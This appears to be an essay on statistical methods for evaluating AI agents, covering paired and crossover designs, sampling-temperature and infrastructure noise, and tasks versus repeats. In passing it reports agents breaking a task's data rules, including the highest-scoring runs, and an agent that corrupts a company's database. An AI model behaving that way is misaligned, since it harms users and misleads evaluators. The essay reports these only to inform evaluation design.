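The comparison with medicine fails because an engineer can copy an agent and its environment. A patient can't take the drug and the placebo separately in the same month, so the doctor has to alternate them and accept the risk that the effects of one last into the next period. Two copies of an agent can start the same task at the same time on separate machines, and neither can affect the other unless they share something, such as an account with a usage limit. The engineer should still assign the machines at random, because one may be faster.

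Patients serve as their own controls mainly because they differ so much from one another, and copying also removes that reason. In the notes-file experiment, every run starts from the same copy, so the only differences left to remove are in outside conditions.

Running side by side also saves time. Ten runs of the longest MirrorCode task would take 190 days one after another, 95 days in simultaneous pairs, and 19 days all at once. Running all ten at once would make cycles unnecessary, and the engineer could assign the copies to the arms at random, which would justify Fisher's exact test. But a single outage could ruin the whole experiment, and the engineer couldn't stop early to save money.

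An engineer can even copy a run halfway through. Once the harness has discarded the early text, one copy could continue with its notes and another with the notes deleted. Both would have the same history, which is impossible to arrange in a medical trial. Comparing them would measure the value of reading the notes from that point on, but not the effect of writing them earlier.

Crossover over time is still useful when copying is impossible, such as when the agent works on a live website or is an assistant whose memory of past work is part of what the engineer wants to test. In the second case, a full reset would erase the effect under study, so methods like Liang and Recht's become relevant if there are enough periods.

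### When pairing pays

Pairing the runs weakened the engineer's evidence somewhat. The test within cycles gave a p-value of 1/8, or 0.125, while Fisher's test would have given 0.103 if the engineer had assigned all ten runs without pairing them.

The disadvantage of testing within cycles is much larger before the results are known. If the true success rates are 80% and 20% and outside conditions make no difference, about a third of cycles will end in a tie. The test within cycles ignores ties, so with five cycles, all five must favour notes to bring the one-sided p-value below 0.05. The chance of that is 11%, compared with 38% for free assignment and Fisher's test.

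Pairing makes a comparison more sensitive when the two runs in a cycle tend to succeed or fail together. In a hypothetical experiment with 20 cycles, both runs fail in seven cycles because of heavy server load, both succeed in another seven, and only the run with notes succeeds in the remaining six. The runs with notes therefore succeed 13 times and the runs without notes 7 times. Fisher's test on these totals gives a one-sided p-value of 0.056, because it ignores the pairing and counts the variation between cycles as chance. A one-sided test within cycles gives 1/64, or 0.016, because the run with notes succeeded in all six cycles where the outcomes differed.

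Pairing removes the variation between cycles, but it leaves fewer independent numbers for estimating the remaining noise. For graded scores that follow a bell curve, the break-even point between these two effects is easy to calculate. The table compares matched cycles with the same number of runs at unrelated times.

| Cycles | Share of the variance that must come from conditions shared within a cycle before pairing narrows the 95% interval, on average |
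|---|---|
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 11% |

In the example with varying server load, the share was far above 27%, so pairing helped a lot. The share may be well below 27% for an engineer who runs everything on one reserved machine over a weekend. Old logs can help an engineer decide whether to use cycles. If same-day runs of an agent are no more alike than its runs from different weeks, cycles will probably waste evidence.

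As a compromise, the engineer could have used larger blocks, one of four runs and one of six, with each arm taking half of each block in random order. This allows 6 × 20 = 120 possible divisions instead of 32, and still prevents one arm from getting most of the early runs. If the first two cycles had formed one block and the last three the other, the same results would have given a one-sided p-value of 14/120, or 0.117. The engineer has to choose the blocks before the first run, because the test is valid only if it matches how the runs were randomized.

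## How sampling temperature and infrastructure make identical runs differ

Most of the calculations so far assume that an agent's runs on one task are independent and have the same chance of success. Random sampling of the model's words fits these assumptions well, but slow servers, memory limits and outages may not, because they can spoil several runs at once.

### What temperature does

A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score, *zᵢ*. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

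*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Lowering the temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token wins more often. The table shows two tokens whose scores differ by 1.

| Temperature | Probability of the leading token | Probability of the other token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

An agent makes thousands of such choices in a long run. Even at a temperature of 0.2, a run with 100 choices like this one has a 49% chance of picking a token other than the most likely one at least once.

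The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so software instead always picks the token with the highest score. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same text.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so they can have smaller errors of the same kind.

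Identical runs can differ because a server processes users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the graphics chip splits up its sums, which can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. A small change is enough to reverse the order of two tokens that are nearly tied. Many engineers instead blame the chip's parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that this is not the usual cause, since the same calculation on the same data gives exactly the same answer every time.

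To see how often this happens, the company asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 answers to the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

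Users of a hosted model usually can't install such a fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the output, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought. Agents also read the output of their tools, which may include timings or search results that change from run to run.

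These differences have less chance to grow in short tasks. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models at temperature 0 on 150 tasks that required only the correct function calls. Over ten repeats, the outcome varied on only one task for one model, three for another and four for the third.

### Ten passes through 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures how much full agent runs vary. The researchers tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With each combination, they made ten passes through the set at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten more at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs. The figures after ± are standard deviations between passes.

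| Model (recommended temperature) | Harness | Score at recommended temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
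| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points in only three of the six configurations, although the paper's abstract states that figure without this limit. The spread at temperature 0 was no smaller in any configuration and was larger in four, but ten passes are too few to make any one of those increases convincing.

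The researchers also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, both within roughly the first 1% of a run.

Such small differences can decide whether a run succeeds. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

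The paper calls one pass through the whole task suite a "run", so the 9 runs it needs to detect a two-point gain are 4,500 single-task runs per agent. With nine runs per arm on one task, Fisher's two-sided test would detect an improvement in success rate from 20% to 80% only 63% of the time.

### Why one run is a coin toss and a suite score is steady

A run of a task with success rate *p* scores either 1 or 0, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). A suite score is the average of *N* such runs, one per task. If the runs are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the total score by *N* divides the variance by *N*²:

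variance of the suite score = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *N*².

If *p* is a task's success rate and *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.1 over 500 tasks, the variance of the suite score is 0.1/500, or 0.0002, and its standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. The suite score is steady only because it averages hundreds of independent results, since a single run of a task with a 50% success rate has a standard deviation of 50 points.

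We can check the value of 0.1 against the study's results. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so 37% of tasks would have mixed results. With *x* = *p*(1 − *p*), the probability of mixed results in five runs is 5*x* − 5*x*². Since *x* is never more than 0.25, its average across tasks must lie between 0.075 and 0.10. The formula then predicts a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, close to the measured 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, it predicts 1.0 to 1.2, and the measured value was 1.1. Independent chance in each run therefore seems to explain nearly all the variation in these suite scores.

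Repeating one task many times shows variation between runs that the suite average hides. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each and measured how well the finished programs ranked late flights above punctual ones. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. When pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Scoring noise explains little of this variation, because retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

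Sampling noise can change the score in an ablation even when the removed component has no effect on that score. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed components that run only after the ranking, so removing them could not affect it. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each new run sampled the model again at a temperature of 0.3. Someone who didn't know that these components run after the ranking might have concluded that one of them was harmful.

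### Lowering the temperature changes the agent

In the SWE-bench study, lowering the temperature didn't reduce the noise, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. The other two models' scores changed by at most 1.6 points, so an engineer who sees a small effect on one model can't assume it will be small on another.

Temperature can also reverse a comparison. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, so comparing the two measures the effect of that training. In R2E-Gym, the training appears to raise the score by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but lower it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. Both gaps are too large for chance to explain after ten passes. A developer who tested the models at temperature 0 but planned to use the recommended settings would have chosen the model that does worse at those settings.

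Averaging over repeated runs reduces noise without changing the expected score, whereas lowering the temperature can change that score (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

Determinism would not help the engineer test the notes file either, because five identical runs give no more information than one. The notes arm also needs an extra instruction, and at temperature 0 the wording of that instruction might change what the agent does whether or not the notes are useful. Chen and colleagues found that harmless rewording, such as a general reminder to use the available tools, changed as many as 4% of outcomes even on their short tasks. A deterministic 5–0 split could therefore result from the instruction's wording rather than the notes. The engineer should test at the temperature the agent will use in practice and run each arm several times.

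### Why shared seeds do not keep two runs matched

Another idea is to give both arms the same random seed, so that neither gets better luck. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

so anything that makes the arms succeed and fail together reduces the noise in the comparison. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, showed that this can work very well. On multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, sharing random numbers between very similar models reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. When the models were very different, it made essentially no difference.

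A long agent run loses this advantage almost immediately, because sharing a random number helps only if both arms use it for the same choice. The notes arm has a different prompt from the start, and once the two texts differ, the 500th random number determines a word in unrelated sentences in the two arms. Even at temperature 0, runs of the same agent usually diverge within a few dozen tokens, so rounding differences alone can cause this mismatch.

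Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only with exactly the same model. Some providers don't offer them. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which tested agents on a physics problem, reported that OpenAI's interface had no seed setting at the time.

### Limits on memory and time

The machines that run the agent's commands also affect the result. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model and harness on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than at the strictest setting, where the system shut down an agent's workspace as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

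Raising the limit to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, since agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution.

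The effect depends on the tasks. When Anthropic gave agents five times the usual memory on SWE-bench, the success rate rose by only 1.54 points.

Time limits can matter more than memory. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had hit the time limit. The share was 18% in one harness and 68% in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2, but a time limit up to 32 times as long closed most of the gap, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed. Writing notes also takes time, so a strict limit might make a useful notes file look harmful.

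Terminal-Bench later adopted Anthropic's method of calibrating resources. For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of resources and then chose limits that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Any change to an agent's resources counts as a new major version, and earlier results do not carry over to it. Likewise, an engineer who raises a memory limit after the third cycle should restart the experiment.

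### Good days and bad days

An intermittent disturbance correlates the outcomes of different runs, because runs that happen during the same disturbance tend to fail together. A fixed limit changes what an experiment measures but doesn't create this correlation.

The evidence that ordinary changes in server load have this effect is mixed. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly patterns explained 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging ten answers cancels most of the noise in individual answers, which makes such patterns stand out. The figures imply a correlation of only about 0.025 between two individual answers from the same session.

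*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found even weaker effects. Across 50,173 calls to several models, the hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in correctness, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. In *Agents of Discovery*, an agent's average performance stayed fairly stable over five days. The most runs failed on Monday (five) and Wednesday (four), which the researchers considered normal variation. Anthropic has noticed that agents' success rates change with the time of day but has not measured the effect. None of these studies measured the correlation between agent runs that last many hours, which have more time to hit an outage or a usage limit.

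If every pair of runs in an arm has a correlation of ρ, then for estimating the success rate, *n* runs are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. This is the effective sample size.

| Correlation between runs | Five runs are worth | Ten runs are worth | 100 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.025 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

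If runs under the same conditions have a correlation of 0.3, no number of them can provide more information than 3.3 independent runs. But a correlation that high requires a severe disturbance, such as one that makes the success rate 77% on half of all days and 23% on the other half. A correlation of 0.025 corresponds to rates of 58% and 42%. Ordinary server load is probably closer to the second case, so an engineer with five runs would lose very little information.

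Severe disturbances distort the comparison most when all the runs with notes are done on Monday and all the runs without them on Tuesday. If each day is equally likely to have a 77% or a 23% success rate and the notes have no effect, Fisher's two-sided test still finds a significant difference 15% of the time, compared with 2% under steady conditions. Interleaving runs with and without notes, as in a crossover trial, prevents this.

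The risk is hard to avoid even in a large study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger model with a smaller one that they had run the day before. They had no control over the provider's servers, so an overnight change to the servers could account for part of the larger model's lead.

### Which view suffers most

Of the five views, Bayesian updating is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it multiplies the probabilities of the runs together as if they were independent and can't rely on random assignment if they aren't. Earlier, success rates of 80% and 20% made the engineer's ten results 6.9 times as probable as a shared rate of 50% did. If the arms had run on separate days that varied as in the Monday and Tuesday example, the ratio would be only 3.9. For a perfect 5–0 split, the best possible ratio would fall from 1,024 to 54. The error can also carry over if the posterior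 from one good day becomes the prior for the next experiment. Bayesians can add the effect of the day to their model, but ten runs are too few to estimate its size well, so the answer would again depend on the prior.

If runs are not independent, a power analysis that assumes they are may recommend too few, but a randomised exact test at the end still limits false positives. Random assignment preserves this limit for Fisher's test, the sign test and bets on discordant pairs, but not for Barnard's test or Wald's test on a single arm. Repeated crossover is affected least because it is designed for changing conditions.

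To find out how much this matters, a team would need to measure how similar identical runs are when they happen close together. If an agent succeeds half the time, two runs from the same session have the same outcome 50% of the time if they are independent and 65% of the time if their correlation is 0.3. Telling these rates apart with 80% power on one task takes about 85 pairs of runs, which would cost roughly $43,000 at the lower MirrorCode price.

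A team that regularly runs a benchmark may be able to check whether its runs are independent by comparing the spread of its past suite scores with the spread that the variance formula predicts for independent runs. On 500 tasks, a correlation of 0.025 among all the runs in a pass would raise the standard deviation from 1.4 points to about 5, far more than in any of the 12 configurations in the SWE-bench study. Each pass has to be short enough for an hour of infrastructure problems to affect most of its tasks, or the effect will average out. If the two spreads match, the engineer has good grounds for treating runs as independent and reporting Barnard's p-value of 0.055 for ten freely assigned runs. If the actual spread is clearly larger, the engineer should use only a test that the random assignment justifies.

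## Whether to spend runs on repeats, on tasks or on rebuilt agents

Suppose the engineer could do ten runs per arm instead of five. Ten repeats of the same task would give the most reliable answer about that task that ten runs allow, but almost no information about other tasks. One run on each of ten tasks would show little about any single task but more about the effect of notes files in general. Researchers who want to measure general ability mostly recommend more tasks, while those who need an agent to work on one particular task recommend repeating it.

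### The levels that can vary

| Level | What differs from one to the next |
|---|---|
| Run | The model's sampled words, server conditions |
| Task | How hard the task is, and how much the change helps on it |
| Group of related tasks | The repository, document or template the tasks share |
| Agent | The result of training or searching for an agent all over again |

An experiment can support conclusions about untested tasks only if it includes several independent tasks, and the same applies at other levels, such as runs or harnesses. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis of nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because each benchmark used just two or three harnesses. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model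 rankings by at most about 0.10.

The last level, rebuilding the agent, matters when a procedure builds the agent, for instance by training a model or by trying hundreds of edits to a prompt. Ten runs of one agent test only that agent, and the procedure might produce a much better or worse one next time. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), five repeats of the same training update produced agents that made a particular click between 0% and 86% of the time. Suppose the success rates of rebuilt agents have a standard deviation of 20 points, and individual runs of the same agent have a standard deviation of 40 points. If we compare two procedures on one task using ten runs of a single build from each, the difference has a standard error of 33 points. Running ten builds from each procedure once reduces that to 20 points, but building an agent often costs far more than running it.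 The notes file doesn't raise this problem, because the agent writes its notes afresh in every run.

### The variance of an average effect

Let ω² be the variance of the true effect across tasks and σ² the variance of one run's result. Each arm has *R* runs on each of *T* tasks.

1. On one task, an arm's average has a variance of σ²/*R*. The difference between two arms therefore varies around the true effect on that task with a variance of 2σ²/*R*.
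2. The true effect on a randomly chosen task varies around the average effect with a variance of ω². The observed difference therefore varies around the average effect with a variance of ω² + 2σ²/*R*.
3. Averaging over *T* independent tasks divides this by *T*, which gives

(ω² + 2σ²/*R*) / *T*.

This is the formula for a series of single-patient trials, with tasks in place of patients.

Suppose ω = 0.2 and σ = 0.4. A run's outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4 when the success rate is 80% or 20%, the two rates in the notes-file experiment. If notes raise the success rate by 20 points on average and their effects across tasks follow a bell curve, an ω of 0.2 means they lower it on about one task in six.

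| Ten runs per arm | Claim | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One task, ten repeats | About that task only | 0.18 |
| One task, ten repeats | About tasks in general | 0.27 |
| Five tasks, two repeats | About tasks in general | 0.20 |
| Ten tasks, one run each | About tasks in general | 0.19 |

Multiplying out the formula gives ω²/*T* + 2σ²/(*RT*). Since *RT* is the number of runs per arm, the second term stays the same however the engineer divides those runs between tasks and repeats. The first term shrinks as tasks are added. If a new task costs no more than a repeat, spreading the runs over more tasks is never worse for a general claim. Even an unlimited number of repeats on one task would leave a standard error of 0.20, slightly more than the standard error from one run on each of ten tasks.

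Most of the gain comes from the first few extra tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures whether written instructions called skills help agents, uses four tasks with three repeats for each combination of settings. With the values above, the standard error for one model and harness is 0.19 under that design and 0.17 with 12 tasks run once each.

Data from a single task also contain no information about ω, so the engineer would calculate a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.27. With several tasks, the engineer can estimate the uncertainty from how much the differences vary across tasks, but the estimate is poor when there are only a few. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.8 standard errors each way with five tasks and 2.3 with ten, or about 56 and 43 points.

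The engineer could keep the five cycles and simply use a different task in each, and the sign test would still be valid.

### Counting repeats as tasks

Suppose an experimenter runs both arms 20 times on each of five tasks, then analyses the results as 100 independent comparisons. With the same ω and σ, the calculated standard error is 0.06, but the correct one is 0.11. If the change has no effect on average, the experimenter will find a "significant" effect about 27% of the time. This mistake is called false replication, and more repeats make it worse, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the differences between tasks remain.

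The remedy is to average the repeats on each task, then treat each task as one observation. Jarmak did this in the CodeProbe rerun, where three repeats of five tasks gave five paired observations, not fifteen.

Related tasks cause a similar error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group of related tasks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one Anthropic model, the clustered standard error on DROP was three times the ordinary one.

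The effect of drawing tasks from the same source varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the details. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. By the effective-sample-size formula for correlated runs, ten problems from one template give as much information as 1.3 independent problems. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same repository had a correlation of about 0.03, so forty tasks from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

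### How much tasks differ for one agent

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs).

An ICC of 1 means that every repeat of a task ends the same way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the ICC by running agents 64 times on each question. The questions were all of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and 50 from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents.

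| Questions | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 23% correct, ICC 0.56 | 62% correct, ICC 0.77 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23% correct, ICC 0.66 | 54% correct, ICC 0.75 |
| GAIA level 3 | 7% correct, ICC 0.30 | 44% correct, ICC 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 64% correct, ICC 0.74 | 77% correct, ICC 0.50 |

Six other models had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71 on FRAMES. Mustahsan and colleagues read a low ICC as a sign of an inconsistent agent, but it can also mean that the tasks are equally hard. GPT-4o's runs varied less on level 3 than on level 1 (a variance of 0.04 against 0.08). Its ICC was lower on level 3 because it failed nearly every question there, so its average score varied little from question to question.

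Mustahsan and colleagues also compare two ways to spend 400 runs. With 100 questions and four runs each, the standard error is 68% lower than with ten questions and 40 runs each. This figure assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, while their ICCs imply ratios of 0.4 to 3.4. Those ratios still give a reduction of 61% to 67%, so using more questions remains the better choice. Once every available question is in use, repeats are the only way to reduce the error further. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends running each task several times, which fits its benchmark's fixed set of 500 tasks.

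### Why a comparison needs less breadth

These figures describe one agent's score, but the engineer wants the difference between two arms. A hard task is usually hard for both arms, so running both on the same tasks cancels much of the variation in difficulty. The remaining variance, ω², is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two arms' true success rates. Miller calculates it with the same formula used earlier for shared seeds. For GPT-4o with search, the variance between FRAMES questions was 0.174. If both arms had that variance and their success rates had a correlation of 0.89, ω would be 0.2, less than half the standard deviation of either arm. Two versions of the same agent may have an even higher correlation.

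Miller used this to calculate how much repeats help. In one example with 198 questions, the minimum detectable difference falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Collecting the same total number of answers from 1,980 questions, with one answer each, would lower it to 4.2. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does the paired and clustered calculations automatically.

Later measurements make repeats look better than Miller's example did. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually adds more noise than variation between tasks. In one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from tasks was about a sixth of that from runs. If σ is 0.4, that ratio makes ω about 0.09. For a general claim, ten repeats of one task would then have a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for ten tasks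 run once each, so repeating the task would lose little precision.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested this choice on a real comparison of two search strategies. Both made four web searches before answering a question, but one planned all four in advance and the other adjusted its later searches to what it had found. They tested three experimental designs, each using about 34 million tokens.

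| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions gave the most precision per token. The result per dollar was less clear, because each new question needs new searches and model input that can't be read cheaply from a cache. The data couldn't show whether the first or the last design gave more precision per dollar.

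### Choosing informative tasks

Adding a task helps little if both arms always pass it or always fail it, as happened on most of Khatri's tasks. If a change shifted the log odds of success equally on every task, and raised a 50% success rate to 73%, it would raise a 5% rate only to about 13%.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) suggests keeping only tasks with past pass rates of 30% to 70%. On seven benchmarks this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the agent rankings still correlated with the full rankings at about 0.9 or higher. Random selections of the same size did worse on average, and their correlation could fall as low as 0.54. The rule needs results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in the range. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites research in which random sampling was hard to beat, particularly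 for systems unlike those already tested.

Selecting tasks this way also limits the result to tasks of that kind. If they make up 40% of an agent's work and notes make no difference to the rest, a 20-point benefit in the experiment is an 8-point benefit overall. The engineer should also select tasks using earlier runs, because choosing them by the experiment's own results would favour tasks that went well by luck.

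Another way to use old results is to repeat some tasks more than others. *Position* (2025) recommends running a small pilot to estimate the standard deviation of each task's results, then allocating runs in proportion to it. But three pilot runs of a task with a 50% success rate all end the same way 25% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule would give no more runs to one of the tasks that need them most. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a small pilot can make such a plan less efficient than an even split.

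### The case for staying on one task

None of the arguments for breadth apply when the claim is about a single task. If an agent keeps corrupting one company's database, the engineer who changes the harness needs to know whether the agent stops corrupting that database. Ten runs per arm on that database give a standard error of 0.18. Spreading them over ten databases would leave one run per arm on it, with a standard error of 0.57.

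Repeats also reveal rare behaviour, which matters most on tasks where a failure is dangerous. An agent that does something harmful in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of doing it at least once in ten runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of their 312 flight-delay runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data. If they had run each of the six pairings only once, they would have had an 82% chance of seeing no violations. They don't present their design as a substitute for a broad benchmark, since it can't show how an agent does on other tasks.

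The most common reason for depth is cost. If preparing a task costs *c* and each run costs *r*, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses

*R* = (σ/ω) × √(*c*/*r*)

runs per arm on each task. With ω = 0.2, an environment that costs $5,000 to build and runs at $251 each, that is about nine runs per arm. When the environments already exist, one run per arm on each task is best.

### What an estimate of ω would settle

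The engineer needs ω to judge how far a result on one task applies to others and how many repeats an expensive new environment justifies. In the table, σ is fixed at 0.4 and each run costs $251.

| ω | Standard error for a general claim, one task run ten times per arm | Same, ten tasks run once per arm | Best repeats per arm if a new task costs $250 | Best repeats per arm if a new task costs $5,000 |
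|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 1 | 4 |

A careful experiment on one task supports a general claim nearly as well as a broad experiment does when ω is 0.05, but provides almost no support for one when ω is 0.4.

To estimate ω², the engineer calculates the variance of the observed differences between tasks and subtracts 2σ²/*R*, the part due to variation between runs. Skipping the subtraction makes tasks look more different than they are. The ICC formula that Mustahsan and colleagues give omits a similar correction, which explains most of the gap between their estimates for GPT-4o on GAIA level 3: 0.34 with eight runs per question and 0.30 with 64.

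A small pilot can't estimate ω² well. With 20 tasks and three runs per arm on each, an ω² of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.05, and those 120 runs would cost about $30,000. Ning and colleagues saw this instability. On the same 48 questions, the share of variance they attributed to questions fell from 70% with two search runs per question to 32% with five.

Published results for individual tasks can provide an estimate of ω without new runs. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without written skills on 87 tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, summarises an earlier version in which skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points on average. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering, and the pass rate fell on 16 of 84 tasks. If the effects followed a bell curve, the average gain and the share of tasks with a lower pass rate would imply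 a standard deviation of about 18 points between tasks, including some noise from the runs. Skills supply knowledge that an agent lacks, so their benefit may vary more than that of a notes file. Until someone publishes similar results for notes files, 0.2 is a reasonable guess for ω. The engineer's 60-point lead from five runs per arm would then have a standard error of 25 points for the task itself and 32 for tasks in general.

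## Whether a promising result survives a second test

Developers rarely test only one idea. If the engineer tries several versions of the notes file and keeps the one with the best results, luck helps to choose the winner. Suppose six variants are identical and each succeeds in 50% of runs. With five runs each, any one variant has a 6/32 chance of scoring four or five, so the chance that at least one of the six does so is

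1 − (1 − 6/32)⁶ = 71%.

The best of the six would succeed in 77% of its runs on average, but the same variant would average 50% in five new runs. Choosing the best variant exaggerates its success rate whether or not anyone runs a significance test. Low power also exaggerates significant results, even when only one idea is tested.

The engineer can correct for the number of variants by dividing the 0.05 threshold by six, which gives 0.0083. With five runs per arm, Fisher's one-sided test reaches that level only if the variant succeeds in all five runs and the baseline fails in all five. A variant that really raises the success rate from 20% to 80% produces that result 11% of the time. Alternatively, the engineer can use a Bayesian method that pulls the leader's estimate towards the average of all the variants. With a prior centred on 50% and worth 20 runs, four successes in five runs give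 an estimate of 56%. Both corrections are sound, but they leave very little evidence, so it usually makes more sense to test the winner again.

### Screening and confirming

A screen-and-confirm design has three steps:

1. Run every variant and the unchanged agent (the baseline) a few times, and take the leader as the candidate.
2. Write down the candidate, the new tasks, the number of runs and the rule for passing.
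3. Run the candidate and the baseline on the new tasks, and apply the rule once.

Because the second set of results did not influence the choice of candidate, an ordinary test of them needs no correction for the number of variants. Fresh runs on the old tasks would be enough to remove the luck of the first runs, as in Jarmak's CodeProbe rerun. New tasks also guard against a change that works only on the tasks the developer used to tune it. An engineer who cares about a single task can confirm the result on that task.

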